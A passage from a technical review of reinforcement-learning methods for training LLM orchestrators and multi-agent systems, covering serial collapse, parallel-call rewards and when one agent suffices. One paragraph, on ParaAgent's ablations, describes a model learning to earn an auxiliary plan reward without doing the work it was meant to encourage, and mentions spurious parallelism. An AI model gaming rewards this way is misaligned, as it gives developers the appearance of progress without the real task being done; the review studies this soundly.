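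The bonus seems to work only if the model is first trained on demonstrations. When Yuan and colleagues skipped supervised fine-tuning, the orchestrator stopped using tools and answered in a single turn. They explain that without it, the model seldom produced calls the software could execute, so most of its attempts failed.

After training, ParaManager called the three models almost equally often, and no tool accounted for more than a quarter of its calls. The untrained model had sent most calls to GPT-OSS-20B. Yuan and colleagues see this change as a sign that the orchestrator uses the models' complementary strengths. But the orchestrator could also have learned a more complicated fixed routine, because a policy that always calls the same three tools would earn the full score for variety. The overall shares don't show which happened, since they don't show whether the choice of tools changes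 with the question.

### ParaAgent and the order of calls

*ParaAgent* (Yue, Wang and colleagues, 2026) rewards a model for working out which calls can run in parallel. The agent, also with 4 billion parameters, alternates between searching a large library for suitable tools and calling them, and it can run several searches or several calls at once. Before it calls any tools, it writes a plan that lists them, states which calls need the results of others, and arranges the calls in layers. All calls in a layer run together.

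For the electricity question, the searches for Spain and Poland don't depend on each other, so both belong in the first layer. The comparison needs both sets of prices, so it belongs in a later layer.

Yue and colleagues built a graph of 50,011 tools to check such plans automatically. Several language models voted on whether one tool needs another's output, which produced 147,503 links. The reward for a plan depends on four checks: whether the tools are among those the agent found, whether the stated dependencies match the graph, whether the order respects them, and how much of the plan the agent carried out. The agent gets credit for a good plan only to the extent that the final answer is also good. The reward doesn't count parallel calls, so adding a pointless one earns nothing by itself.

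On ToolBench, a benchmark of tasks that require finding and using tools, ParaAgent solved 59.9% of tasks within two attempts. The best result with GPT-4.1 was 55.5%. ParaAgent did better than GPT-4.1 on tasks that need several tools but worse on tasks that need only one. It took about two actions per turn, compared with at most 1.1 for the other systems.

The other systems also show that parallel calls alone don't improve results. When only prompted to work in parallel, Qwen3-4B solved 29.3% of tasks, compared with 30.9% when it made one call at a time. Qwen3-32B's success rate fell much more, from 41.0% to 31.6%. An outcome reward would therefore push either model towards working serially, at least at first.

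Two ablations show what the plan reward contributed. These figures count a single attempt per task.

| Training | ToolBench | API-Bank | Turns per task |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full reward | 49.7% | 24% | 3.76 |
| No plan reward | 44.6% | 18% | 3.52 |
| Plan reward even when the answer is wrong | 40.6% | 20% | 3.43 |

Without the plan reward, the agent took fewer turns rather than falling back on a long series of single calls. Yue and colleagues suggest that it made calls before the results they depended on were ready. If so, it made too many calls in parallel, the opposite of serial collapse. Fewer turns could also mean that it gave up earlier, and the ablation doesn't report calls per turn. API-Bank has only 50 tasks, so the differences there amount to two or three tasks.

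Rewarding plans even when the answer was wrong led to worse results on ToolBench than not rewarding plans at all. The researchers attribute this to plans that are consistent but leave out tools the task needs. Spurious parallelism is similar, in that the model learns to earn an auxiliary reward without doing the work the reward was meant to encourage. Yue and colleagues counter the problem by tying the plan reward to the answer's correctness throughout training, while Moonshot gradually removes its auxiliary reward.

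A dependency graph is also harder to build for sub-agents than for tools. A tool has fixed inputs and outputs, but an orchestrator creates each subtask during the run, so no graph can list the dependencies in advance.

### s3 and teams without an orchestrator

Jha, Faria and colleagues (2026), in *s3*, rewarded neither parallel work nor communication. Four copies of a small model work at the same time, each on its own copy of the task. They have no leader or assigned roles, but can send each other messages. If at least one of them finds the right answer, the whole team earns

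R = 1 − 0.25 × (share of the token allowance used)

Otherwise it earns nothing. Each message uses tokens, so it slightly lowers the reward unless it helps the team succeed or finish sooner.

In one task, each of four agents receives a private number, and the team must return all the numbers in order. A model with 0.6 billion parameters learned this without demonstrations and succeeded on 93% of new problems. Early in training, about half of the teams included an agent that never sent its number. By the end, every agent sent its number to everyone exactly once in about 80% of teams. When each agent earned a reward only for its own answer, the success rate was 13%. These agents learned to wait for the others' numbers before sending their own, and many never sent theirs.

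No agent can solve this task alone, so the outcome reward was enough to teach cooperation. Moonshot's oversized tasks rely on the same principle. In the second task, the agents search a branching maze for an exit and can divide up the branches by sending messages. This is closer to an orchestrator's usual situation, because each agent can succeed by itself.

Here, training without messages lowered the team's success rate by 19 percentage points, and agents that could communicate overlapped about half as much in the rooms they explored. But the four-agent team's lead over four agents that had trained alone was not statistically significant after correction for multiple comparisons. With six agents, the lead was about seven percentage points and was significant. These models had learned from demonstrations before reinforcement learning. Without demonstrations, the four-agent team had no significant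 advantage over agents that had trained alone.

The experiment used very small models and one training run per condition. It also can't test serial collapse directly, because all the agents start automatically. It shows that a shared reward can teach agents to divide up work, but an orchestrator must first decide to start them.

### Training an orchestrator without the bonus

*From Delegation to Coordination* contains the closest public test of serial collapse. Its system, LEAD-RL, gives no reward for delegating, finishing quickly or saving tokens. Unlike PARL, it trains the orchestrator and the sub-agents together, as one model in two roles. The researchers argue that freezing the sub-agents prevents the two roles from adapting to each other. Freezing them can also cause a mismatch if the developer later uses the updated model in both roles.

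The orchestrator learns from the team's result. If the judge finds a sub-agent's report helpful, the sub-agent shares in the team's successes but not its failures, and if the judge finds it harmful, the sub-agent shares only in the failures.

For comparison, the researchers also trained the orchestrator with frozen sub-agents, as Moonshot did, but with no bonus for parallel work. The table gives BrowseComp results for a model with 124 billion parameters, 5.1 billion of them active at a time. The speed-up is the total steps divided by the critical steps. It is 1 for an agent that works alone, and would be about 2 for the uneven plan above and 3.8 for the even one.

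| Training | Accuracy | Critical steps | Speed-up |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 58.0% | 251 | 1.69 |
| SFT | 72.5% | 403 | 1.35 |
| SFT, then RL with frozen sub-agents | 70.4% | 422 | 1.42 |
| SFT, then RL on both roles with shared credit | 71.0% | 323 | 1.39 |
| SFT, then LEAD-RL | 73.5% | 244 | 1.71 |

Serial collapse did not occur. With frozen sub-agents and no reward for parallel work, the speed-up rose slightly, from 1.35 to 1.42. LEAD-RL, also without such a reward, raised it to 1.71 and cut the critical steps by 39%.

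The run with frozen sub-agents lasted about 35 updates, which may be too few for a collapse to appear. An average speed-up can also hide a growing share of questions on which the orchestrator works alone. The drop in critical steps under LEAD-RL is a clearer result than the differences in accuracy between the trained versions, which are small. BrowseComp has 1,266 questions, so each score has a standard error of about 1.2 points.

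The model's scores before training suggest why the starting point matters. It scored 59.0% alone and 58.0% with sub-agents, so an outcome reward would not have encouraged delegation. After SFT and LEAD-RL, it scored 66.5% alone and 73.5% with sub-agents. The researchers don't report the model's solo score after SFT, but its accuracy with sub-agents had already risen by 14.5 points at that stage. The demonstrations had probably taught the model to delegate well enough to improve accuracy before reinforcement learning began, which would explain why the orchestrator kept delegating without a bonus.

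Moonshot's announcement of *Kimi K2.5* calls serial collapse a common failure, and its engineers may well have seen it often. But neither the announcement nor the report's main text shows a run where it happened, and the academic ablations don't reproduce it. A bonus for parallel work is most likely to be needed when the model delegates badly at first and can still earn a decent reward by working alone. When demonstrations have already taught the model to delegate well, or the task is too large for one agent, rewarding the result alone may be enough.

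## Orchestrators that learned varied workflows

Some orchestrators, including Conductor, Puppeteer, Maestro and ToolOrchestra, use multi-step workflows after reinforcement learning even though they were trained without a temporary bonus like Moonshot's. These four are evidence against any general law that training leads to a simple pipeline. The evidence is stronger if the developers measured the variety of workflows rather than only gave examples, and if the model showed little of that variety before training.

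### Writing the whole workflow in advance

*Learning to Orchestrate Agents in Natural Language with the Conductor* (Nielsen, Cetin and colleagues, 2025) describes the Conductor, a 7-billion-parameter model trained to write a complete workflow of up to five steps before any of them runs. For each step, the Conductor chooses a worker model, writes an instruction in plain language, and decides whether the worker sees the earlier replies. The software runs the steps in order and returns the last worker's output. The workers are GPT-5, Gemini 2.5 Pro, Claude Sonnet 4 and three smaller open models, one of which is used in two modes.

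The team trained Qwen2.5-7B with GRPO on 960 problems in mathematics, programming, academic knowledge and general reasoning, using 64 rollouts per question. A correct answer earned a reward of 1, a readable workflow with a wrong answer earned 0.5, and an unreadable workflow earned 0. The reward did not penalize calls, yet the trained Conductor averaged three steps.

A web article with the same title, Sakana AI's *Learning to Orchestrate Agents in Natural Language with the Conductor*, says the Conductor queries a single model for simple factual questions and sets up planners, coders and verifiers for hard programming problems. Nielsen and colleagues did find a difference between tasks when they compared the number of steps on two benchmarks. The Conductor mostly used two workers on MMLU's knowledge questions and three or four on LiveCodeBench. "A single model" is a simplification, although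 the Conductor does sometimes use just one. The evidence for the roles is weaker because it consists of chosen examples. In one, Claude studies a programming problem, Gemini plans a solution and GPT-5 writes the code.

Some of this structure was already in the prompt, which explains that a step can refine an earlier solution and gives four worked examples. In one, two models answer a medical question independently and a third checks them. In another, two models attempt a mathematics problem, a third verifies their work and a fourth finalises the answer. The researchers present some outputs as typical of the trained Conductor, and one of these answers the same medical question with almost the same plan.

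The planners and coders are better evidence of learning, because none of the four examples involved programming. When the team used examples from the training tasks instead, accuracy on LiveCodeBench fell from 64.3% to 58.3%. The team suggests that unrelated examples stop the model from copying a ready-made strategy. With no examples, accuracy fell to 54.9%, but the team does not report whether the workflows also became shorter.

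### How much the Conductor's extra steps contribute

The team also trained a version that chose the workers but gave each the same instruction to solve the question. It scored 58.6% on LiveCodeBench, 5.7 points below the full Conductor, but trailed it by less than a point on the other three benchmarks. No experiment limited the Conductor to one step, which would have directly tested the value of longer workflows.

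During training and in the main comparison, each worker could write at most 4,096 tokens and had its reasoning set to the minimum. Under these limits, the Conductor averaged 72.4% on four benchmarks, and the best single worker, Gemini 2.5 Pro, averaged 64.1%. Calling the best worker for each benchmark once per question would have averaged 68.5%. As a rough estimate, about half of the Conductor's lead could therefore come from choosing a good model. The rest probably isn't just the result of making more calls, because GPT-5's LiveCodeBench score stayed at about 57.5% when it could revise its own answer up to five times.

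The workflows added less once the workers could reason at length. With GPT-5 in every role, the Conductor then scored 82.6% on GPQA Diamond, compared with 82.3% for GPT-5 alone, a difference of less than one question. On BigCodeBench, a programming benchmark, the difference was about one problem out of 148. The Conductor reached 87.5% on GPQA Diamond when it could also use the other workers, so most of its advantage there came from combining different models.

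Without training for the Conductor's role, Gemini 2.5 Pro did about as well as the trained 7B model on GPQA Diamond and AIME 2025. It had the same prompt and a pool of the three strongest workers. On LiveCodeBench, however, it scored 70.3%, while the trained model scored 83.9%. Nielsen and colleagues explain that Gemini misjudged which workers were good at programming, a mistake that training can correct.

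To let the Conductor react to results, the team also trained a recursive version that reads the result of its first workflow and either accepts it or writes a second workflow. Across BigCodeBench, the team found that the second workflows used GPT-5 less and Claude and Gemini more. This dynamic switching suited the task because GPT-5 was the weakest of the three there. The gain was small, about three more problems solved out of 148.

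### Fewer agents and more loops

Dang, Qian and colleagues (2025) trained an orchestrator, the "puppeteer", in *Multi-Agent Collaboration via Evolving Orchestration*. It picks the next agent given the previous agents' outputs. Each agent combines a model with a way of working, such as critique or refinement, and sometimes a tool. The puppeteer chooses among these agents but doesn't write instructions for them. By default, it follows up to three paths in parallel, each with up to four steps, and a majority vote decides the answer.

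The puppeteer is based on a 70-billion-parameter Llama model that NVIDIA had trained to score text. The researchers trained it with REINFORCE, a simpler relative of GRPO, on arithmetic, exam questions, software development and writing. The reward is the quality of the final result minus a penalty for computation, which is larger for later steps.

With large models as agents, the average score rose from 68.9% to 77.3% during training. With small models, it rose from 62.7% to 63.2%. Token use fell in almost all settings. In the large-model setting, the puppeteer also learned to stop earlier and used fewer agents.

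Dang and colleagues treated each agent in the workflows as a point and each hand-over as an arrow, then measured the density of the arrows and the number of cycles, in which work returns to an earlier agent. Both increased, which the researchers interpret as closer collaboration with more verification and refinement.

These measures can also rise when a workflow becomes simpler. Suppose four agents each act once, in the order A, B, C, D. Three of the twelve possible arrows are present, so the density is 0.25, and there is no cycle. If the puppeteer instead alternates between two agents, A, B, A, B, both possible arrows are present, so the density is 1, and there is a cycle. This is true even if the puppeteer follows the same routine on every question. In one published example, several separate chains shrink during training until a single agent does the continuous reasoning. The main text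 says the structures vary between tasks, but its statistics do not show whether the next step depends on the previous result.

The workflows seem to help on most tasks. When every agent used Llama-3.1-405B, the trained system averaged 74.5%, compared with 57.8% for that model alone. But much of this difference came from arithmetic with very large numbers, where a code interpreter obviously helps. On MMLU-Pro, a harder version of MMLU, both scored 76.0%.

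### Follow-up calls that became selective

Wu, Zhai and colleagues (2026), in *MAESTRO*, describe a change during training that would be hard to explain if reinforcement learning always favored simple workflows. Their 4-billion-parameter orchestrator, based on Qwen3-VL-4B-Thinking, answers questions about images. In each of up to four turns, it can call one of five expert models, attach one of five skills (prepared procedures for tasks such as reading charts or counting objects) and write a query. It then reads the reply and either calls again or answers. They trained it with GRPO on 9,200 questions. A correct answer added 1 to the reward, malformed output subtracted 1, and calls carried no penalty.

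During the first 50 updates, the orchestrator often made several calls per question and sometimes produced invalid ones. It then settled on one call per straightforward question. After about 100 updates, it began making follow-up calls selectively, for example when one look at a high-resolution image was not enough. A team that stopped training at update 60 might have concluded that the orchestrator had converged to a simple pipeline.

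This account would be strong evidence with call counts, but Wu and colleagues give none for any stage of training. They illustrate the final behaviour with examples. In one, the orchestrator asks an expert to find the bars for 2010 in a chart, then asks a chart specialist for the value of one of them. They also report a common failure in which the orchestrator chooses one skill for a question that falls between two categories and doesn't reconsider.

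The researchers write that the selective calls arose purely from the outcome reward. But the prompt tells the model to check whether it needs more evidence, permits repeated calls and lists the kinds of question each expert handles best. It also forbids the model from answering the question itself, which may have kept it from learning to answer directly.

Average accuracy on ten benchmarks rose from 52.7% before training to 70.1% after it. About half of this gain could come from learning to make valid calls, because a version trained only to produce well-formed output, with no reward for correct answers, reached 61.3%. The team attributes the entire gain to better routing. Training without the format penalty gave 57.0%, because the model often wrote a call and an answer together, which blocked the call and left the small model's own answer. Removing the experts lowered accuracy by 12.1 points,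 but no run allowed only one call, so the value of follow-up calls is unknown.

Early in training, the multi-turn workflow was sometimes much worse than answering directly. On V*, a test of finding small details in large images, the untrained model scored 77.0% when it answered alone and 41.4% when it could call experts. After training, it scored 88.0% with the experts. Maestro learned to use the richer strategy despite its poor early results, though the instruction not to answer alone may have made this easier.

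### Fewer calls to the strongest model

In *ToolOrchestra*, Su, Diao and colleagues (2025) trained an orchestrator at NVIDIA for much longer workflows. The orchestrator, based on Qwen3-8B, can take up to 50 turns. In each turn it reasons, calls a search engine, a code interpreter, another model or a task-specific function, and reads the result. The researchers generated about 4,000 tasks in ten areas such as travel and medicine, and removed any that an agent could solve without taking an action. They also added general reasoning questions and varied the available tools and their prices.

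ToolOrchestra used GRPO with a reward that is zero for a wrong answer. For a correct one, the reward is a sum of accuracy, low cost, low delay and the number of calls to each tool, weighted by the user's preferences. In one published example, the user wants to keep confidential data on a private server. The weights are 1 for local search and two open models, and 0 for everything else, so a correct rollout gets a higher reward the more often it calls those tools. ToolOrchestra is not a clean test of what an outcome reward teaches, because for some users the reward directly encourages extra calls.

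The table compares Qwen3-8B before and after training, with the same tools. Humanity's Last Exam contains expert-level questions, FRAMES requires combining facts from several articles, and τ²-Bench simulates customer service.

| | Before training | After training |
|---|---|---|
| Humanity's Last Exam | 30.6% | 37.1% |
| FRAMES | 68.9% | 76.3% |
| τ²-Bench | 72.3% | 80.2% |
| Calls per task | 12.0 | 8.2 |
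| Calls to GPT-5 per task | 6.0 | 1.6 |
| Cost per task, first two benchmarks | 27.6 cents | 9.2 cents |

The untrained model already made many calls, half of them to GPT-5, so the long workflows did not emerge from training. Training reduced the total number of calls and spread them more evenly. The orchestrator also worked with models it had not seen in training, scoring 73.8% on FRAMES with a largely new set of models.

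The call counts are averages over the three benchmarks, so, like ParaManager's overall shares, they do not show how much the choice of tools depends on the question. There is some evidence that long workflows help. When Su and colleagues raised the test-time limit from 10 turns to 20, 50 and 100, every model they tested improved on Humanity's Last Exam.

### Comparison with xRouter

| System | Starting model | Cost penalty | Limit | Workflow | Training tasks |
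|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| xRouter | Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct | Yes | 3 turns | Stepwise | Easy to hard reasoning problems, small talk, simple facts |
| Conductor | Qwen2.5-7B | No | 5 steps | Written at once | Mostly difficult mathematics, programming and reasoning |
| Puppeteer | 70B Llama-3.1 variant | Yes | 4 steps on each of 3 paths | Stepwise | Arithmetic, exam questions, software, writing |
| Maestro | Qwen3-VL-4B-Thinking | No | 4 turns | Stepwise | Specialised questions about images |
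| ToolOrchestra | Qwen3-8B | Depends on the user | 50 turns | Stepwise | Tasks that require actions, general reasoning questions |

The starting model probably doesn't explain the difference, because xRouter and the Conductor began from nearly the same model and Maestro began from a smaller one. xRouter's three-turn limit can explain why it didn't produce long workflows, but not why it didn't make single follow-up calls.

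The cost penalty probably matters, but it does not always produce a simple pipeline. ToolOrchestra still made about eight calls per task. Training shortened the workflows in both penalised systems that started with long ones, at least when the puppeteer, one of the two, directed large models. Dang and colleagues write that without the penalty their system would revert to large-scale collaboration, possibly with better results.

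Writing the whole workflow at once may make complex strategies easier to find. A model that has just listed a planner is more likely to list a coder next, so the two choices don't have to coincide by chance. This can't be the whole explanation either, because Maestro builds its workflows one step at a time.

Two other differences seem more important. First, the four successful systems could produce multi-step workflows from the start of training. The Conductor received examples, Maestro's prompt invited further calls, the untrained puppeteer already built several chains, and Qwen3-8B already made twelve calls per task. But the untrained routers in the xRouter study tended to answer directly. Training could therefore select among multi-step workflows in the four systems, while xRouter may rarely have sampled one.

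Second, making more than one call probably helped these orchestrators more often than it helped xRouter. The Conductor's workers could do little reasoning during training, Maestro's experts were small and specialised, and the NVIDIA team had removed tasks that needed no action. xRouter, in contrast, could send a self-contained problem to GPT-5 or o3-Pro, which often solved it in one call.

None of these studies isolates any of these differences in a controlled experiment. The Conductor team came closest by removing the examples from the prompt, but it reported only accuracy for that version. A useful test would train the same 7B model with and without examples, and with workers that reason briefly or at length, and count the steps in the resulting workflows. The need for extra calls would be the better explanation if the workflows shrank whenever the workers could reason at length, and the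 starting point would be the better one if they shrank whenever the examples were missing.

### Which orchestration decisions the systems train

The systems also differ in how much of the orchestrator's job they train. The table uses the five decisions from Zhang's survey.

| Decision | Conductor | Puppeteer | Maestro | ToolOrchestra |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| When to start a sub-agent | Sets the number of steps in advance | At each step | At each turn | At each turn |
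| Whom to use | A worker model | An agent with a fixed role | An expert and a skill | A tool or model |
| How to communicate | Writes instructions and controls access to earlier replies | Not trained | Writes a query | Writes the tool's inputs |
| How to combine results | Can assign this to a worker | Fixed majority vote | Writes the answer | Uses them in its next step |
| When to stop | Only at the end of a plan | Chooses a "Terminator" agent | Gives an answer | Through its choice of steps |

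The Conductor offers the most control over communication, but its LiveCodeBench score fell from 64.3% to 61.2% when it could choose exactly which earlier replies each worker saw, instead of only all or none.

No method in Zhang's collection explicitly trains stopping, yet the collection includes Puppeteer, which learns when to stop because ending the run is one of its possible actions and each further step lowers the reward. Maestro also learns when to answer, and the recursive Conductor learns whether to accept its first result. "Explicitly" must therefore mean with a training signal specifically for stopping. None of the four systems has one, and they learn to stop from the same reward that trains every other decision.

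That signal may be too weak to make stopping consistent. In two published runs on the same simple programming problem, the recursive Conductor labeled its first result correct, but it stopped there in one run and requested two more checks in the other. A dedicated signal could compare stopping with making one more call from the same point, and reward the call only if it raised the chance of a correct answer enough to justify the extra call. Peng and colleagues' test of individual zooms applied a similar idea to a visual agent.

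## When the simple pipeline is the better choice

For many questions, the model should stop after the first call. This suggests a rival explanation for simple pipelines, which is that training drops complex behaviour because the tasks do not reward it. If so, better exploration or credit assignment would change little, because the simple pipeline is already the best policy. This explanation assumes that one strong call already solves most of the training questions, and that the errors and compute added by further steps outweigh the errors they fix.

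### How often one call is enough

Some training sets consist mostly of easy questions. According to *WebSailor* (2025), more than half of the rollouts in WebDancer, an earlier dataset for web-search agents, contain only two tool calls, and almost none contain more than ten. For its own training, *WebSailor* kept only rollouts with more than five calls.

When some questions are harder than others, reinforcement learning can teach a model to match its effort to the question. The Conductor, for example, used fewer workers on easier questions. The search agent in *SE-Search* (2026) searched less as training went on, while its accuracy rose. By the end, it averaged about 1.0 searches per single-fact question and 1.54 per multi-hop question. In *QuarkMedSearch* (2026), reinforcement learning cut the average number of tool calls used to reach a correct answer from 28.1 to 24.0 on one benchmark and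 from 40.0 to 37.1 on another. Accuracy rose slightly on both, so the agent had probably been making redundant calls.

*AdaTooler-V* (Wang, Feng and colleagues, 2025) measured how much tools helped with each of its training questions, which were about images or videos. A 72-billion-parameter model attempted each question eight times with tools, such as cropping, and eight times without. The difference in accuracy is the question's Tool Benefit Score, ΔS. If the model succeeds six times with tools and four times without, ΔS is +0.25. Some questions had negative scores because the model was less accurate with tools.

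The researchers then trained a 7B model with an extra reward of

0.6 × ΔS × exp(−2 × ((n − n_max) / n_max)²)

where n is the number of tool calls in the rollout and n_max is the most it may make. When ΔS is −0.5, a rollout with the maximum number of calls loses 0.30 and one without calls loses only 0.04. When ΔS is positive, the reward grows with every call up to the maximum, even if one call would have been enough.

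Supervised fine-tuning had taught this model to call tools on many images simple enough to answer directly. During reinforcement learning, its responses quickly became shorter while training accuracy rose from about 60% to 70%. Wang, Feng and colleagues attribute the shorter responses to the loss of unnecessary calls. That is plausible, but their reward penalised calls on these questions, so the run does not show what an outcome reward alone would have done.

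For xRouter, nobody has tested the first premise. Running GPT-5 once on every training question would show how many needed anything more.

### When extra steps add errors

*Towards a Science of Scaling Agent Systems* (Kim, Gu et al., 2025) compared single agents with four kinds of team in 260 combinations of model, team structure and benchmark. Single agents and teams had the same prompts, tools and maximum total number of reasoning rounds. On financial analysis, where agents can research different sources separately, the best kind of team scored 63.1% and the single agent 34.9%. On PlanCraft, a set of Minecraft crafting tasks, the single agent scored 56.8% and the teams between 17.0% and 34.6%.

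Records of individual runs suggest why. To craft a wall, a single agent looked up the recipe, moved the materials and crafted the item. In a team, only the third agent did necessary work, while the first researched the recipe and the second checked an inventory that everyone could already see.

Teams of agents tended to do worse than a single agent once the single agent succeeded on more than about 45% of tasks. WorkBench, a set of office tasks, was an exception: the single agent scored 62.9%, but a team of agents that debated as equals reached 66.4%. The study also estimates that independent agents amplify errors 17.2 times, but this figure measures the extra work caused by failed coordination. The share of failed tasks rose only by a factor of 1.1 to 1.3.

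There is also a theoretical argument for using one agent. Tran and Kiela (2026), in *Single-Agent LLMs Outperform Multi-Agent Systems on Multi-Hop Reasoning*, consider an agent with context C that passes messages M to other agents. Since M is computed from C, it cannot contain more information about the correct answer Y:

I(Y; C) ≥ I(Y; M)

Here I is mutual information, which measures how much knowing one quantity reduces uncertainty about another. A single agent that used its context perfectly would therefore do at least as well as a team working from its messages. But real models overlook details in long contexts. The argument also doesn't apply to calls that bring in new information, such as search results or a stronger model's knowledge, and an orchestrator makes many of its calls for that purpose.

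Tran and Kiela tested four models on two multi-hop benchmarks with equal limits on reasoning tokens. With 500 tokens, single agents averaged 39.0%, debating agents 38.0% and agents working in sequence 37.6%. The teams did better with 100 tokens, but that limit was too low for any system to reason usefully. A sequential team using Gemini 2.5 Pro did beat the single agent on one benchmark at 500 tokens, by 66.0% to 60.0%, but the budgets may not have been equal because the single agent's visible reasoning was well below its limit.

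These experiments support the second premise for some tasks, particularly short sequential ones. But the agents were prompted rather than trained to work together, so the results show how an orchestrator would likely perform at the start of training, not how well it could perform afterward.

### Problems whose steps must run in order

Some problems leave little room for parallel work, however good the orchestrator is. *The Serial Scaling Hypothesis* (Liu, Preechakul and colleagues, 2025) illustrates this with Sudoku. A solver can fill in many blanks of an easy puzzle independently, but in a hard puzzle each blank depends on others, so extra solvers don't help.

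Their formal definition uses circuits of simple logic gates. A problem is parallel if a circuit can solve it with at most polynomially many gates per layer, relative to the input size, and a number of layers that grows no faster than a power of the logarithm of that size. Any other problem is inherently serial. Liu, Preechakul and colleagues hypothesise that mathematical question answering, sequential decision-making and the simulation of many interacting bodies are inherently serial. Their hypothesis depends on the widely held but unproved assumption that some problems solvable in polynomial time are not parallel in this sense.

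Experiments on reasoning fit the hypothesis. In *Scaling Reasoning Tokens via RL and Parallel Thinking* (2026), a model solving competitive programming problems scored about 49% when it repeatedly checked and revised one solution, and about 45% when it used the same 160,000 tokens for parallel attempts. Parallel attempts became useful once further revision stopped helping.

The hypothesis is about the hardest cases of each problem, and many practical cases have shortcuts or good approximate solutions. At most, it can justify a lack of parallel processing. If xRouter's mathematics problems were inherently serial, that would help explain why it made no parallel calls, but not why it never switched models or refined an answer, since moving to a stronger model after a bad reply and revising a draft already happen in sequence.

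### Which task properties favour several agents

Ke, Ming and colleagues (2026), in *MAS-Orchestra*, built a benchmark called MASBENCH to test task structure directly. Most of its problems are artificial arithmetic puzzles in which some quantities depend on others, so the researchers could vary one property at a time. They used GRPO to train a 7B orchestrator that writes the whole team's workflow in advance, rewarding correct answers and not penalizing calls. The table shows whether this team beat a single agent that used the same model as the team's sub-agents.

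| Property | What increases | With Qwen2.5-7B | With GPT-OSS-120B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Depth | Steps in the longest dependent chain | No | No |
| Horizon | Intermediate answers needed later | Yes | No |
| Breadth | Results that one step must combine | Yes | No |
| Parallel | Independent sub-problems | Yes | No |
| Robustness | Steps with a misleading note | Yes | Yes |

Ke and colleagues conclude that teams help most when a sub-agent is capable but not yet reliable on the whole task. That matches the first premise, since a stronger model leaves less for a team to add. But they trained only the team's orchestrator, not the single agent, and they did not equalise the budgets. Some of the team's advantage with the weaker model could therefore come from training.

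The result for misleading notes has the same problem. With GPT-OSS-120B, the single agent scored almost zero, but so did a team whose orchestrator had trained without such notes. A single agent trained with misleading notes might also learn to ignore them.

MASBENCH also provides evidence against the simplest form of the rival explanation. On long dependent chains, the orchestrator often used separate agents to read the problem, solve it, verify the result and give the answer, although this worked no better than using one agent. Because calls carried no penalty, training put little pressure on the orchestrator to drop the unhelpful steps.

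On public benchmarks, separately trained orchestrators learned different workflows. The HotpotQA orchestrator often used one search agent, then one agent to write the answer. The orchestrator for BrowseComp-Plus, a harder search benchmark, typically ran three or four searches in parallel and scored 11.0%, compared with 8.6% for the search agent alone. Both orchestrators were trained with the same method, so the HotpotQA workflow was probably simpler because the questions were easier.

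### More parallel work without more speed

Even when a task can be divided, doing more of it in parallel does not always save more time. *SwarmBench* measures the saving by dividing the time the work would take in sequence by the time it actually takes. Gemini 3 Flash saved the most time while running only a moderate number of sub-agents at once. Kimi K2.5 ran the most sub-agents at once but saved less time, possibly because they repeated work or waited for one another.

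The benchmark lists single-agent scores beside swarm scores, but only Claude Haiku 4.5 appears in both lists. Each task has 50 examples.

| Task | Haiku alone | Haiku directing a swarm |
|---|---|---|
| Mathematics | 31.6 | 44.0 |
| Batch downloads | 40.1 | 34.3 |
| Questions about many documents | 16.1 | 40.4 |
| Reviews from several perspectives | 65.4 | 78.2 |
| Causes of software failures | 3.2 | 2.0 |
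| Treasure hunt | 0.5 | 6.0 |
| Long articles | 26.2 | 40.5 |
| Broad web searches | 7.0 | 19.1 |

The swarm could use five other models and exceed the single agent's budget, so orchestration may not explain its whole lead. On broad web searches, a vote among the models in the pool scored 26.7, higher than Haiku's swarm.

Haiku did better alone on the download task, which is more surprising because the task has about 11 files per example and looks ideal for parallel work. When GPT-5.4 directed sub-agents from the same pool, the score was 87.8. The task can therefore benefit from orchestration, but Haiku orchestrated poorly, so judging the strategy by its first attempts would have led to the wrong conclusion.

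### A test for traps and optima

A developer can find out whether a simple policy is a trap by forcing the model to use the alternative:

1. Choose a specific complex strategy, such as asking a cheap model first and a stronger one if the reply fails a check. Make every rollout follow it.
2. Train the model until its score with this strategy stops improving, using demonstrations if necessary.
3. Train a simple strategy just as thoroughly and give it the same budget, for example by letting it reason longer or vote among several answers.
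4. Compare the two on new questions under the original reward.

The simple policy is a local optimum if the complex strategy outperforms it after further training. That training has to come before the comparison because a strategy can perform worse at first and better with practice. If the complex strategy still performs worse, the simple pipeline is the better choice.

The equal budget matters because extra computation can look like a benefit of teamwork. *PACE* (Sajjadi Mohammadabadi, 2026) re-examined nine studies that compared teams with single models. In 53 of 123 comparisons where a team beat one answer from a single model, the team was no longer ahead when the single model could sample several answers. In one of the studies, a single answer was correct 67.0% of the time, a debate among five agents 71.5%, and a majority vote among five independent answers 74.7%. The first round of the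 debate already contained the five answers needed for that vote.

Simple and complex systems can be compared without exactly equal budgets. Sajjadi Mohammadabadi proposes that the complex system has no advantage if the simple one scores at least as well with the same or fewer resources. The complex system shows an advantage only if it outscores a simple one that uses the same or more resources. Any other result is inconclusive.

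In the debate example, generating only one answer is still the worst policy if the reward doesn't penalize extra answers. Comparing strategies at equal budgets shows whether the complicated structure helps, while the original reward, including any penalty for calls, shows whether the extra computation is worthwhile. The test is more conclusive when the complex strategy wins, because a loss may only mean that the developer chose the wrong complex strategy or trained it badly.

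### What published results can settle

*Scaling Long-Horizon LLM Agent via Context-Folding* (2025) comes closest to the test. It compares two agents trained on BrowseComp-Plus under the same set-up, one that opened a single branch at a time to handle part of the task and one that could run several branches at once. The parallel agent averaged about 2.3 simultaneous branches and read 110 web pages to the other's 80, but the two scored about the same. Parallel branching therefore had no clear advantage in accuracy here, though it might have saved time. The paper suggests that these questions may reward following one lead deeply, and that parallel work may be better suited to broader searches.

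*Learning Adaptive Parallel Reasoning with Language Models* (2025) reports the opposite result for a model that can split its reasoning into parallel threads. Reinforcement learning raised the average number of threads from 6.1 to 8.2, and the model was faster and more accurate than a serial baseline. The threads ran on additional processors, so the advantage at equal waiting time may not hold at equal total computation.

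For coding, whether a single agent is the better choice may depend on the budget. *When Are Parallel Subagents Effective for Coding?* (2026) finds that in ordinary runs, a single agent does at least as well as several at equal cost. In extended runs, several agents overtake it late, unless their code breaks. Telling the single agent to probe the reference program first narrows the gap. The study compares prompted agents and does not examine training.

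In AdaTooler-V, a version with tools averaged 65.9% on four benchmarks, only 0.4 points above a version trained by reinforcement learning without them. The full system averaged 69.9%, but it also had supervised demonstrations and the adaptive reward. Training a tool-free model on equally good demonstrations would show how much of the remaining gain comes from the tools.

The earlier zooming experiments also suggest that the tool adds little once training is over, although having it available during training seemed to help.

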